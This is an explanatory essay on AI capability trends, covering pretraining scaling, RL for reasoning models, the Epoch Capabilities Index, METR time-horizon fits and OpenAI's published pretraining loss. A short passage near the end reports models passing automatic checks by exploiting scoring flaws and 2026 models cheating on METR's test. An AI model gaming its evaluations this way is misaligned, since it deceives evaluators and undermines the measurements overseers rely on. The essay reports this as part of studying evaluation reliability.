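Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, wrote in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, that deep learning was hitting a wall. In April 2024 he argued that language models had reached diminishing returns.

Sutskever's claim was narrower and concerned only pretraining. He also told Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", which does not suggest that he expected progress to stop. He had a commercial reason to play down the importance of size, since his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had much less money than its rivals.

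OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the model's developers, each whole number in a GPT name means about 100 times as much compute, so half a number means about ten times as much. The developers said that they could still predict the test loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports later figures from OpenAI that put the loss at about 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.90 for GPT-4o, a difference of 3%. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a slightly smaller drop when compute increases tenfold from Chinchilla's scale. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own program code and hasn't published GPT-4o's training compute. But it gives no sign that the scaling law, which had always predicted small gains from large increases in compute, had failed.

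The curve of loss over time no longer matched the curve of loss against compute, because developers had mostly stopped making pretraining runs bigger. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes little growth in pretraining after GPT-4 apart from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon quietly retired. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds that the pretraining scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were close, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining never stopped working and had just become boring, though he would still like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against compute.

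### Rewards for correct answers

The new approach was already public when Sutskever spoke to Reuters. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

To train such a model, developers start with a pretrained one and give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem. The training program rewards the attempts that pass and adjusts the weights to make their tokens more probable. Nobody has to write out solutions, so the method works wherever answers are easy to check. The model must already succeed occasionally, because if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no correct attempt to reinforce. Raschka describes pretraining as equipping the model with knowledge and post-training as letting the model use it.

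Reasoning models also use more inference compute. A network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer has far more opportunity than one that answers at once to try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

Developers could now increase two more inputs, RL compute and inference compute. OpenAI published two charts with o1 showing that accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of each input. For o3, which it announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025, OpenAI used about ten times as much of both as it had for o1 and still saw gains. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, o3 scored 87.7%, compared with 78% for o1.

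### One scale from many tests

To compare these gains with earlier ones, researchers need a measure that covers the whole period, but Epoch AI finds that models reach the top of a typical benchmark within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. A model needs results on at least four of them to get a score.

The method comes from the statistics of school exams, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m has one ability, θ. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, d, and a slope, a, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

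score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

A computer then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. These invented benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1:

| Model's ability | Score on an easy benchmark (difficulty 130) | Score on a hard benchmark (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 170 | 98% | 88% |

The two best models score about the same on the easy benchmark but clearly differ on the hard one. Scores from models tested on both show how much harder the hard benchmark is, which makes it possible to compare a model tested only on the easy benchmark with one tested only on the hard one.

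Rearranging the formula gives ln(score/(1 − score)) = a(θ − d). If ability (θ) rises by the same number of points each year, the score on every benchmark follows an S-curve over time. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the ECI and a flattening curve on a single benchmark.

Epoch AI fixed the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130, and equal steps on the scale need not be equally useful. The index also inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks, and developers may have trained their models specifically to do well on some of those benchmarks.

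### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's published losses with ability scores. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. The loss and the first set of scores below come from Faisal's report of Kaplan's article, in which Anthropic used an internal version of the ECI. The last column has Epoch AI's public scores.

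| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Score, Anthropic's version | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.90 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147.1 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version and 18 points higher on the public one, though their losses are almost the same. Even an 18-point gain would take about three years at the six points a year that Epoch AI finds for non-reasoning models, but OpenAI made it in eleven months. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to RL. The effect of RL can't be separated from that of working longer at inference by comparing losses, because o3 had more of both.

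Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss have about equal scores, which is consistent with Kaplan's conclusion because the models they tested were pretrained on the same text and had no further training.

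The table also helps explain the disappointment with GPT-4.5. It scored about 11 points more than the original GPT-4 from two years earlier, which was close to the usual rate of improvement for non-reasoning models. But o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks before GPT-4.5, had scored five points higher than it. GPT-4.5 looked like a failure because reasoning models were improving faster.

### Testing for an acceleration

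Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace on four metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Ability across many benchmarks | Strong |
| Time horizon, from the evaluation group METR | The length of tasks that models can complete, on a logarithmic scale | Strong |
| Combined mathematics index | Ability on problems from school competitions to research level | Strong |
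| WeirdML V2 index | Writing machine-learning programs for unusual tasks | None |

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each metric. One was a single straight line, one was a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and one was a line that could bend. The other five curved upward, and the hyperbola steepened fastest. To see which would have forecast best, they fitted each curve to only the early data and measured its errors over the next six months, then repeated the test with one more observation each time until the data ran out. They reached the same broad conclusions with all four ways they prepared the data, which included counting only record-setting models and counting only the main releases of three companies.

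Across the first three metrics, the pair of separate lines did best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On any single metric, several of the steepening curves did about as well, so the study could not determine the exact growth rate or the shape of the curve. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, because it requires a category of model that OpenAI had not yet released in early 2024.

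On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not prepared them for such tight limits. The index also has only about a year of data that predates reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the acceleration may be weaker in fields where answers are hard to check automatically.

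In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI to April 2024, when the pace of the best models rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The April date is a problem for the view that reasoning models caused the change, since the first came out in September, but the one-off jump in scores may explain it. In September 2024, a line through the public scores of the leading reasoning models is about five points above the line for the others. If the slopes are 14 and 6 points a year, the two lines cross 5/(14 − 6), or roughly 0.6, years earlier. Fitting two joined lines to the scores would therefore tend to place the change some months before the jump that caused it.

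The break was also less general than the industry-wide curve suggests. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of notes by a pseudonymous writer, separated the ECI by company in late 2026 and found that only OpenAI's models had accelerated in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no speed-up. OpenAI then led the field for a while, so its acceleration appeared in the industry-wide curve.

### Straight lines and exponential bills

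OpenAI's two o1 charts impressed many people because accuracy climbed so steadily. In Forethought's essay on such charts, the philosopher Toby Ord objected that the horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers on them. A straight line on such a chart means

accuracy = a + b·log₁₀(C), and so C = 10^((accuracy − a)/b)

If each extra ten percentage points requires ten times the compute, 30 extra points require 1,000 times the compute, so costs rise exponentially.

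Ord's second objection was that simply repeating attempts can produce the same line. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. One success is enough if a program can recognise a correct solution. A hypothetical test might contain equal numbers of five kinds of problem, which the model solves with probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% per attempt.

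| Attempts per problem | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 93% |

From 10 to 10,000 attempts, every tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points, although the model never improves. *Large Language Monkeys* tested repeated attempts with real models and benchmarks and found similar lines. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but pointed out that the shape of OpenAI's charts couldn't show this. Better evidence would be a steeper line or a higher plateau than repeated attempts produce over the same range of compute.

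The results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, had the same weakness. The released versions of o1 scored 25% to 32%, and o3 scored 76% to 88%. But OpenAI had tuned this version of o3 for the benchmark, and even its cheaper setting used over ten times the inference compute of o1's cheaper setting. Its more expensive setting used over 1,000 times as much and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, for work that an untrained person would do for $3. Ord assumed that better methods and cheaper chips would together cut costs about fourfold a year. At that rate, costs would take five years to fall by a factor of 1,000, so he saw the results as a preview of what might be affordable around 2030.

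That estimate depends on how fast prices fall. If they fell tenfold a year, the wait would be three years. In response to Ord's later work on the subject, Epoch AI said that high costs per use might not last, because the price of reaching a given level of ability drops quickly. For example, developers can train a small model on the written reasoning of a large one.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a different objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). The cost per task can rise because models use more compute on the same work, or because they do larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person. Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $3 and a person charges $100. If next year's model does a ten-hour job for $30, the cost is ten times higher but still 3% of the human price. If it instead costs $30 to do the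 one-hour job, that is 30% of the human price, and further increases like this would make the model uneconomic.

Redwood Research argues that most recent progress probably did not come from the second, unsustainable kind of spending. For tasks that frontier models complete about half the time, the cost of a successful run has been estimated at roughly 3% of what a human would cost, with no increase as the models improved. This estimate is compatible with Ord's reading of the o3 chart, which concerned a single demonstration on puzzles of fixed size, but it weakens the inference that the whole acceleration came from higher spending.

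Inference compute also can't replace training indefinitely. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher at any given amount of inference compute. To make up for a tenfold reduction in training compute, a model needs about 25 times as much inference compute.

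### A sigmoid for reinforcement learning

Developers had been increasing RL compute without anything like the scaling laws for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed one, in which R is the share of attempts that pass and C is the RL compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. This is the ordinary sigmoid with the logarithm of compute in place of time. Far above C_mid, the remaining gap A − R shrinks approximately as C^(−B), so the curve approaches its limit as a power law, like the curve for pretraining loss. Unlike the pretraining curve, it starts with slow gains. The team found that sigmoid fits were much more stable than power-law fits.

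The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Every 100 training steps, the team gave the model 1,000 problems it had not trained on and collected 16 answers to each. They fitted curves to the results, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run. In the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the results of the second half.

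Separating the ceiling from the speed matters when a developer chooses between recipes. Both of these invented recipes start at a pass rate of 20% and have B = 1:

| RL compute | Recipe 1 (ceiling 60%, C_mid = 1) | Recipe 2 (ceiling 80%, C_mid = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 10 | 56% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 75% |

Recipe 1 leads at first, so a developer with a small budget would choose it. We could not infer anything about recipe 2 from a flattening curve for recipe 1. Changing the underlying model can also move the curve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, reports that a larger model in the study used a sixth of the RL compute to match and then surpass one with 8 billion parameters.

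In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the sigmoid with a simpler law from other recent work:

R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

where b and C_ref are constants. This one has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail. Yet both laws accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the data on average, since most RL runs end long before the plateau. Extrapolations were highly reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and for average scores, but varied more for coding and planning. Twice is a short distance when OpenAI went up by a factor of ten between o1 and o3. As with other sigmoids, data from the climb say little about where it ends.

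### What the added inputs did to the forecast

The chain from date to compute to loss to score assumed that loss was the only route to a better score. With RL compute R and inference compute I, the rate of progress has three terms:

dS/dt = (∂S/∂L)·(dL/dt) + (∂S/∂log R)·(d log R/dt) + (∂S/∂log I)·(d log I/dt)

Each term is the effect of one input on the score, multiplied by how fast that input is changing. Between GPT-4o and o3, the first term was close to zero, but the score still rose faster than before. Someone who predicted in late 2024 that the loss of OpenAI's released models would improve little for a year would have been mostly right. If they had concluded from this that progress would also be slow, they would have been badly wrong.

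New inputs can grow quickly partly because they start small. If a developer uses 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, raising RL compute tenfold increases total compute by only 9%. A second tenfold rise increases the total by 82%, and a third multiplies it by 5.5. After two or three of these steps, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute. Ord has argued that the gains from scaling compute will therefore weaken.

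No such slowdown had appeared in the ECI by June 2026, when the best public score was still consistent with a rise of about 14 points a year. Pretraining had also begun to contribute to progress again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

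## The length of tasks AI can complete, and the curves fitted to it

While a point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index, METR measures progress in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a piece of work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and used it to plot six years of models on one chart. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the horizon is not a measure of how long the model itself works.

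### From stopwatch to trend line

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program checks every result. These five give an idea of the range:

| Task | Time a person needs |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from a list of four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
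| Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast | 8 hours |

The team paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks and timed them. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no usable time.

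Each model then tried each task about eight times. For each model, the team fitted a curve that relates the chance of success p to the task's length t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. These values are invented but realistic, since this model's 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, and the real models' were four to six times shorter.

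The last step was to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms. Release dates are not used to calculate the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so the method does not force the points onto a line.

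Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together without changing the doubling time. By extending the line, they projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029. They added that the models of 2024 and 2025 suggested a faster pace, which would bring the date forward to about 2027.

### A steeper line since 2023

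o3 was already further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He had earlier seen a case for much faster progress, with horizons of perhaps eight hours by that month. GPT-5 had just come out at 2 hours 17 minutes.

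METR revised the test in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the new set of 228 tasks, which includes 31 that take a person eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the previous version.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using old estimates for the oldest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
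| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns cover mostly the same models, though METR had estimates for fewer of them on the revised tasks. On those tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the fitted line steeper. The intervals for the 2023 row overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161), so the revision by itself is weak evidence of faster progress. The doubling time also shortens down each column, and this is stronger evidence because it happens on both sets of tasks.

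These differences compound quickly. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, and doubling every 3.5 months multiplies it by about 116. In January METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes. Two years of growth from there would bring it to a week and a half of work at the slower rate and nearly four months at the faster one. Two forecasters who agree that growth is exponential could therefore differ tenfold in their predictions for 2028.

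### A sigmoid with its bend in the past

METR had rejected an S-curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and because a sigmoid fitted only to its rising part can have almost any ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reached a different result from METR's own data. In a preprint of 5 February 2026, the three University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted

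h = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁·d + δ₂)))

to the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

METR's exponential and this sigmoid used almost the same numbers but different definitions of a good fit. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Two invented misses show how much that matters:

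| | Real horizon | Curve's value | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 2 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.09 | 5.3 |
| Recent model | 170 minutes | 187 minutes | 289 | 0.009 |

If the curve is fitted in minutes, a 10% miss on the recent model counts over 3,000 times as much as a tenfold miss on the early one. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Their task lengths had risen by a fairly steady number of minutes since late 2024, which a sigmoid can match because its middle is nearly straight. If the curve is fitted in logarithms, the miss on the early model counts for far more, and six years of constant doubling outweigh any one-year trend.

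The logarithmic version suits these data better because the uncertainty grows in proportion to the horizon, whereas squared error in minutes treats it as constant. METR's interval runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for the first GPT-4 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. In both cases the upper end is about four times the lower end.

Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Only the sigmoid was fitted to minimize this error, and they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

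### Two sigmoids multiplied

They also proposed a reason for a bend. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its base ability, from pretraining and ordinary post-training, and its reasoning ability:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Base ability, b, and reasoning, r, are both sigmoid functions of a model's release date, and r counts only for reasoning models. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, just after the first reasoning models were released, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, growth only looked exponential because one technology took over as another flattened.

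Their theorem concerns a simpler case, a product of k sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α apart:

f(x) = ∏ᵢ 1/(1 + e^(−(x − iα))), for i = 1 to k, with α at least 2

| Time x | Approximate behaviour |
|---|---|
| Before 0 | Proportional to e^(kx), an exponential |
| From 0 to kα | exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²), growth that keeps slowing |
| After kα | Between ¼ and 1, a plateau |

Each component adds one unit to the growth rate until its inflection point and almost nothing after it. With three components and inflections at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate is about 3 at time 0, 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and 0.1 at time 14. On a logarithmic axis, the curve can therefore only bend downwards. METR's doubling times got shorter, so the data the theorem is supposed to explain bend upwards. The fitted formula can bend upwards, because the term 1 + γ₂·r stays close to 1 until reasoning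 starts to matter.

The theorem also assumes a fixed number of components. Another technology as important as reasoning would add a sigmoid and postpone the plateau, and the fit can't rule one out. Ge and colleagues accept this and say that predicting the curve then requires predicting breakthroughs, which they leave to others.

They acknowledged that they had judged every curve on the same points they had fitted it to, that their models had more adjustable constants than METR's, that the multiplication was an assumption, and that two components were surely too few. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show only that a plateau was plausible too.

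### Where the next models landed

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. On the original tasks, METR estimated o3's time horizon at 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4's at 109 minutes in July, so a single sigmoid with its inflection in June must level off at around 200 minutes. Measured time horizons well above that would count against the fit.

| Model | Date METR added it | Horizon |
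|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the fit | 19 November 2025 | 2.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last three figures are METR's current ones, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Before the preprint came out, METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. Its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so one could still doubt it, but the result for Opus 4.6 left little room for doubt. The revised tasks give higher estimates for recent models, but even if they raised the ceiling by 55%, as they raised GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling would be less than half of 12 hours.

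The seven-month exponential was also inaccurate. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projects a task length of a little over six hours in July 2026, about half of what Opus 4.6 had already reached in February. Ge and colleagues' two-part model gave nearly the same projection as METR's line until July, so it was wrong by a similar amount.

People who knew the trend well also forecast too low. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours with ten months left in the year.

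*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November, presents METR's first results from a further expanded test. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). According to figures from The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That is roughly 110 days, between the two recent rates METR calculated in January. The plateau that the two-part model predicted for mid-2026 should have shown up by November.

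### When models outgrow the test

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. Opus 4.6 passed so many of the tasks that the 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

More long tasks would help, but calibrating them takes a lot of human time. If four people each attempted ten week-long tasks, they would work 1,600 hours, nearly two-thirds of the human time in the original study. Many attempts would fail and so give no completion time. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

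*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. This would make long tasks look shorter than they should and distort the slope of the trend as well.

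Models can also pass the automatic check without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR's staff review suspicious runs by hand, which is one reason an evaluation takes a week or two. Metavert reports that the strongest models of 2026 began to undermine the test by cheating.

The hardest work to measure is work that has no automatic check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A chart built from checkable tasks would not show a plateau or a sudden improvement in this kind of judgement.

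### Why the doubling might be steady

Small gains in reliability can produce large gains in the length of tasks a model can complete. If a model makes a fatal error in 1% of its steps, it gets through 69 steps half the time. At 0.5% it gets through 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues on how this compounding turns diminishing gains in accuracy per step into exponential growth in task length.

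*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, as it would if the risk of failure were the same for every minute of the task. The success rate would then be p = 2^(−t/h), where t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured a gap of four to six times, so a constant risk per minute is at best an approximation. Tasks of equal length also differ in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, which a single error rate can't explain.

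Compounding does not explain why errors should fall by the same proportion every few months. Developers may simply fix the most common failures first. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs from GPT-4 and 32 from o1. GPT-4's most common failure was repeating an action that had already failed, which it did in 12 runs. o1 failed this way in only 2 runs, and its most common failure was giving up too early, which it did in 16. The samples are small and o1 was failing on harder tasks, but this shift is what we would expect if developers fix the most common failures first.

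It does not predict an exponential unless the causes of failure have a particular distribution. Suppose that developers remove one cause every few months, always the commonest one left:

| How common the causes are | Failures left after n fixes | Growth of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each half as common as the one before | Halves with each fix | Exponential |
| The k-th is proportional to 1/k² | Roughly proportional to 1/n | Close to a straight line |
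| Ten equally common causes | Falls by a tenth of the original total each time | Hyperbola, infinite after ten fixes |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and faster fixing would steepen any of them.

Training data could also set the pace. Records of a week of connected work are rarer than records of a minute of work, and long practice tasks for RL take longer to write and check. Suppose examples become rarer by a constant factor each time the task length doubles, while developers' supply of data grows by a constant factor each year. Then the longest task length with enough examples grows exponentially. This explanation would fit the weaker results on judgement, for which developers can't easily generate practice tasks with reliable rewards. It also implies that the doubling time depends on spending and on how well AI models can produce training tasks, both of which can change.

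Neither explanation implies that the doubling time must stay at seven months, or at 3.6. Kwa and colleagues expected that training models to act as agents, and later the automation of AI research, would speed up the trend, and that slower growth in compute could hold it back. They also noted that a sufficiently general AI could have an infinite horizon. If a model completed at least half of all tasks at every length that people can manage, its success rate would not fall below 50% at any of those lengths. To reach that point, the horizon would have to start growing faster than exponentially.

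### Human hours as a ruler

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether a task that takes humans ten times as long is always harder for a model by the same amount. They refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty rose about as METR assumed over most of the range, but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

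The best models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so it probably inflated their measured rate of growth, but it can't account for the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours a year later, which is a doubling roughly every 100 days. The ends of Opus 4.6's interval give doubling times of 60 and 150 days, both shorter than seven months.

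A more basic objection is that ability has no natural unit. Test results can rank models, but many scales preserve the same ranking. Steady progress on the ECI is an S-curve on a single benchmark, and in human hours it can be an exponential. In METR's formula with β set to 1, a model with horizon h succeeds on eight-hour tasks with probability h/(h + 8):

| Doublings since the start | Horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
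|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 11% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 20% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 33% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 67% |
| 5 | 32 hours | 80% |
| 6 | 64 hours | 89% |

If the doublings come at regular intervals, the first column plotted against time is a straight line, the second is an exponential, and the third is an exact sigmoid, though all three describe the same models. Whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially therefore depends on the scale chosen. A forecast on a stated scale can still be right or wrong. The forecast of a ceiling of about 200 minutes, for example, was wrong.

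Human hours have one advantage over an arbitrary index, since employers pay for them. But the number of hours a task takes depends on who does it. When METR tested models on its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore compares a two-hour horizon to two hours of work by a new employee, who lacks an experienced colleague's background knowledge.

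The choice of tasks matters as much. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons inferred from models' ECI scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This record covers only four months, and the comparison uses inferred horizons rather than ones METR measured. But if the difference in growth rates lasts, the doubling time on checkable tasks won't apply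 to research work.

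## OpenAI's training loss from GPT-3.5 to 2026

Measuring pretraining loss requires only text that the model has not seen, rather than a list of tasks and timed humans, so it avoids most of the difficulties with METR's time horizons. However, developers rarely published it, so outsiders could not use it to follow the strongest models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that all developers adopt the measure. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing calls at the time for AI companies to slow down together, with no agreement on how to arrange or enforce it.

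Pachocki begins by arguing that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from training one good predictor on a very large body of text, even if they look like separate methods for separate abilities. A predictor is equivalent to a compressor, because an ideal compression program uses −log₂(p) bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. Likely tokens therefore get short codes and surprising ones long codes. Dividing the loss by ln 2, or 0.693, gives the average number of bits per token.

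### The published values

OpenAI tested its base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German account of the post, lists the main values and the abilities that Pachocki connects with them. The two middle columns convert the loss into other units.

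| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Bits per token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 | Useful step-by-step reasoning, from which reasoning models grew |
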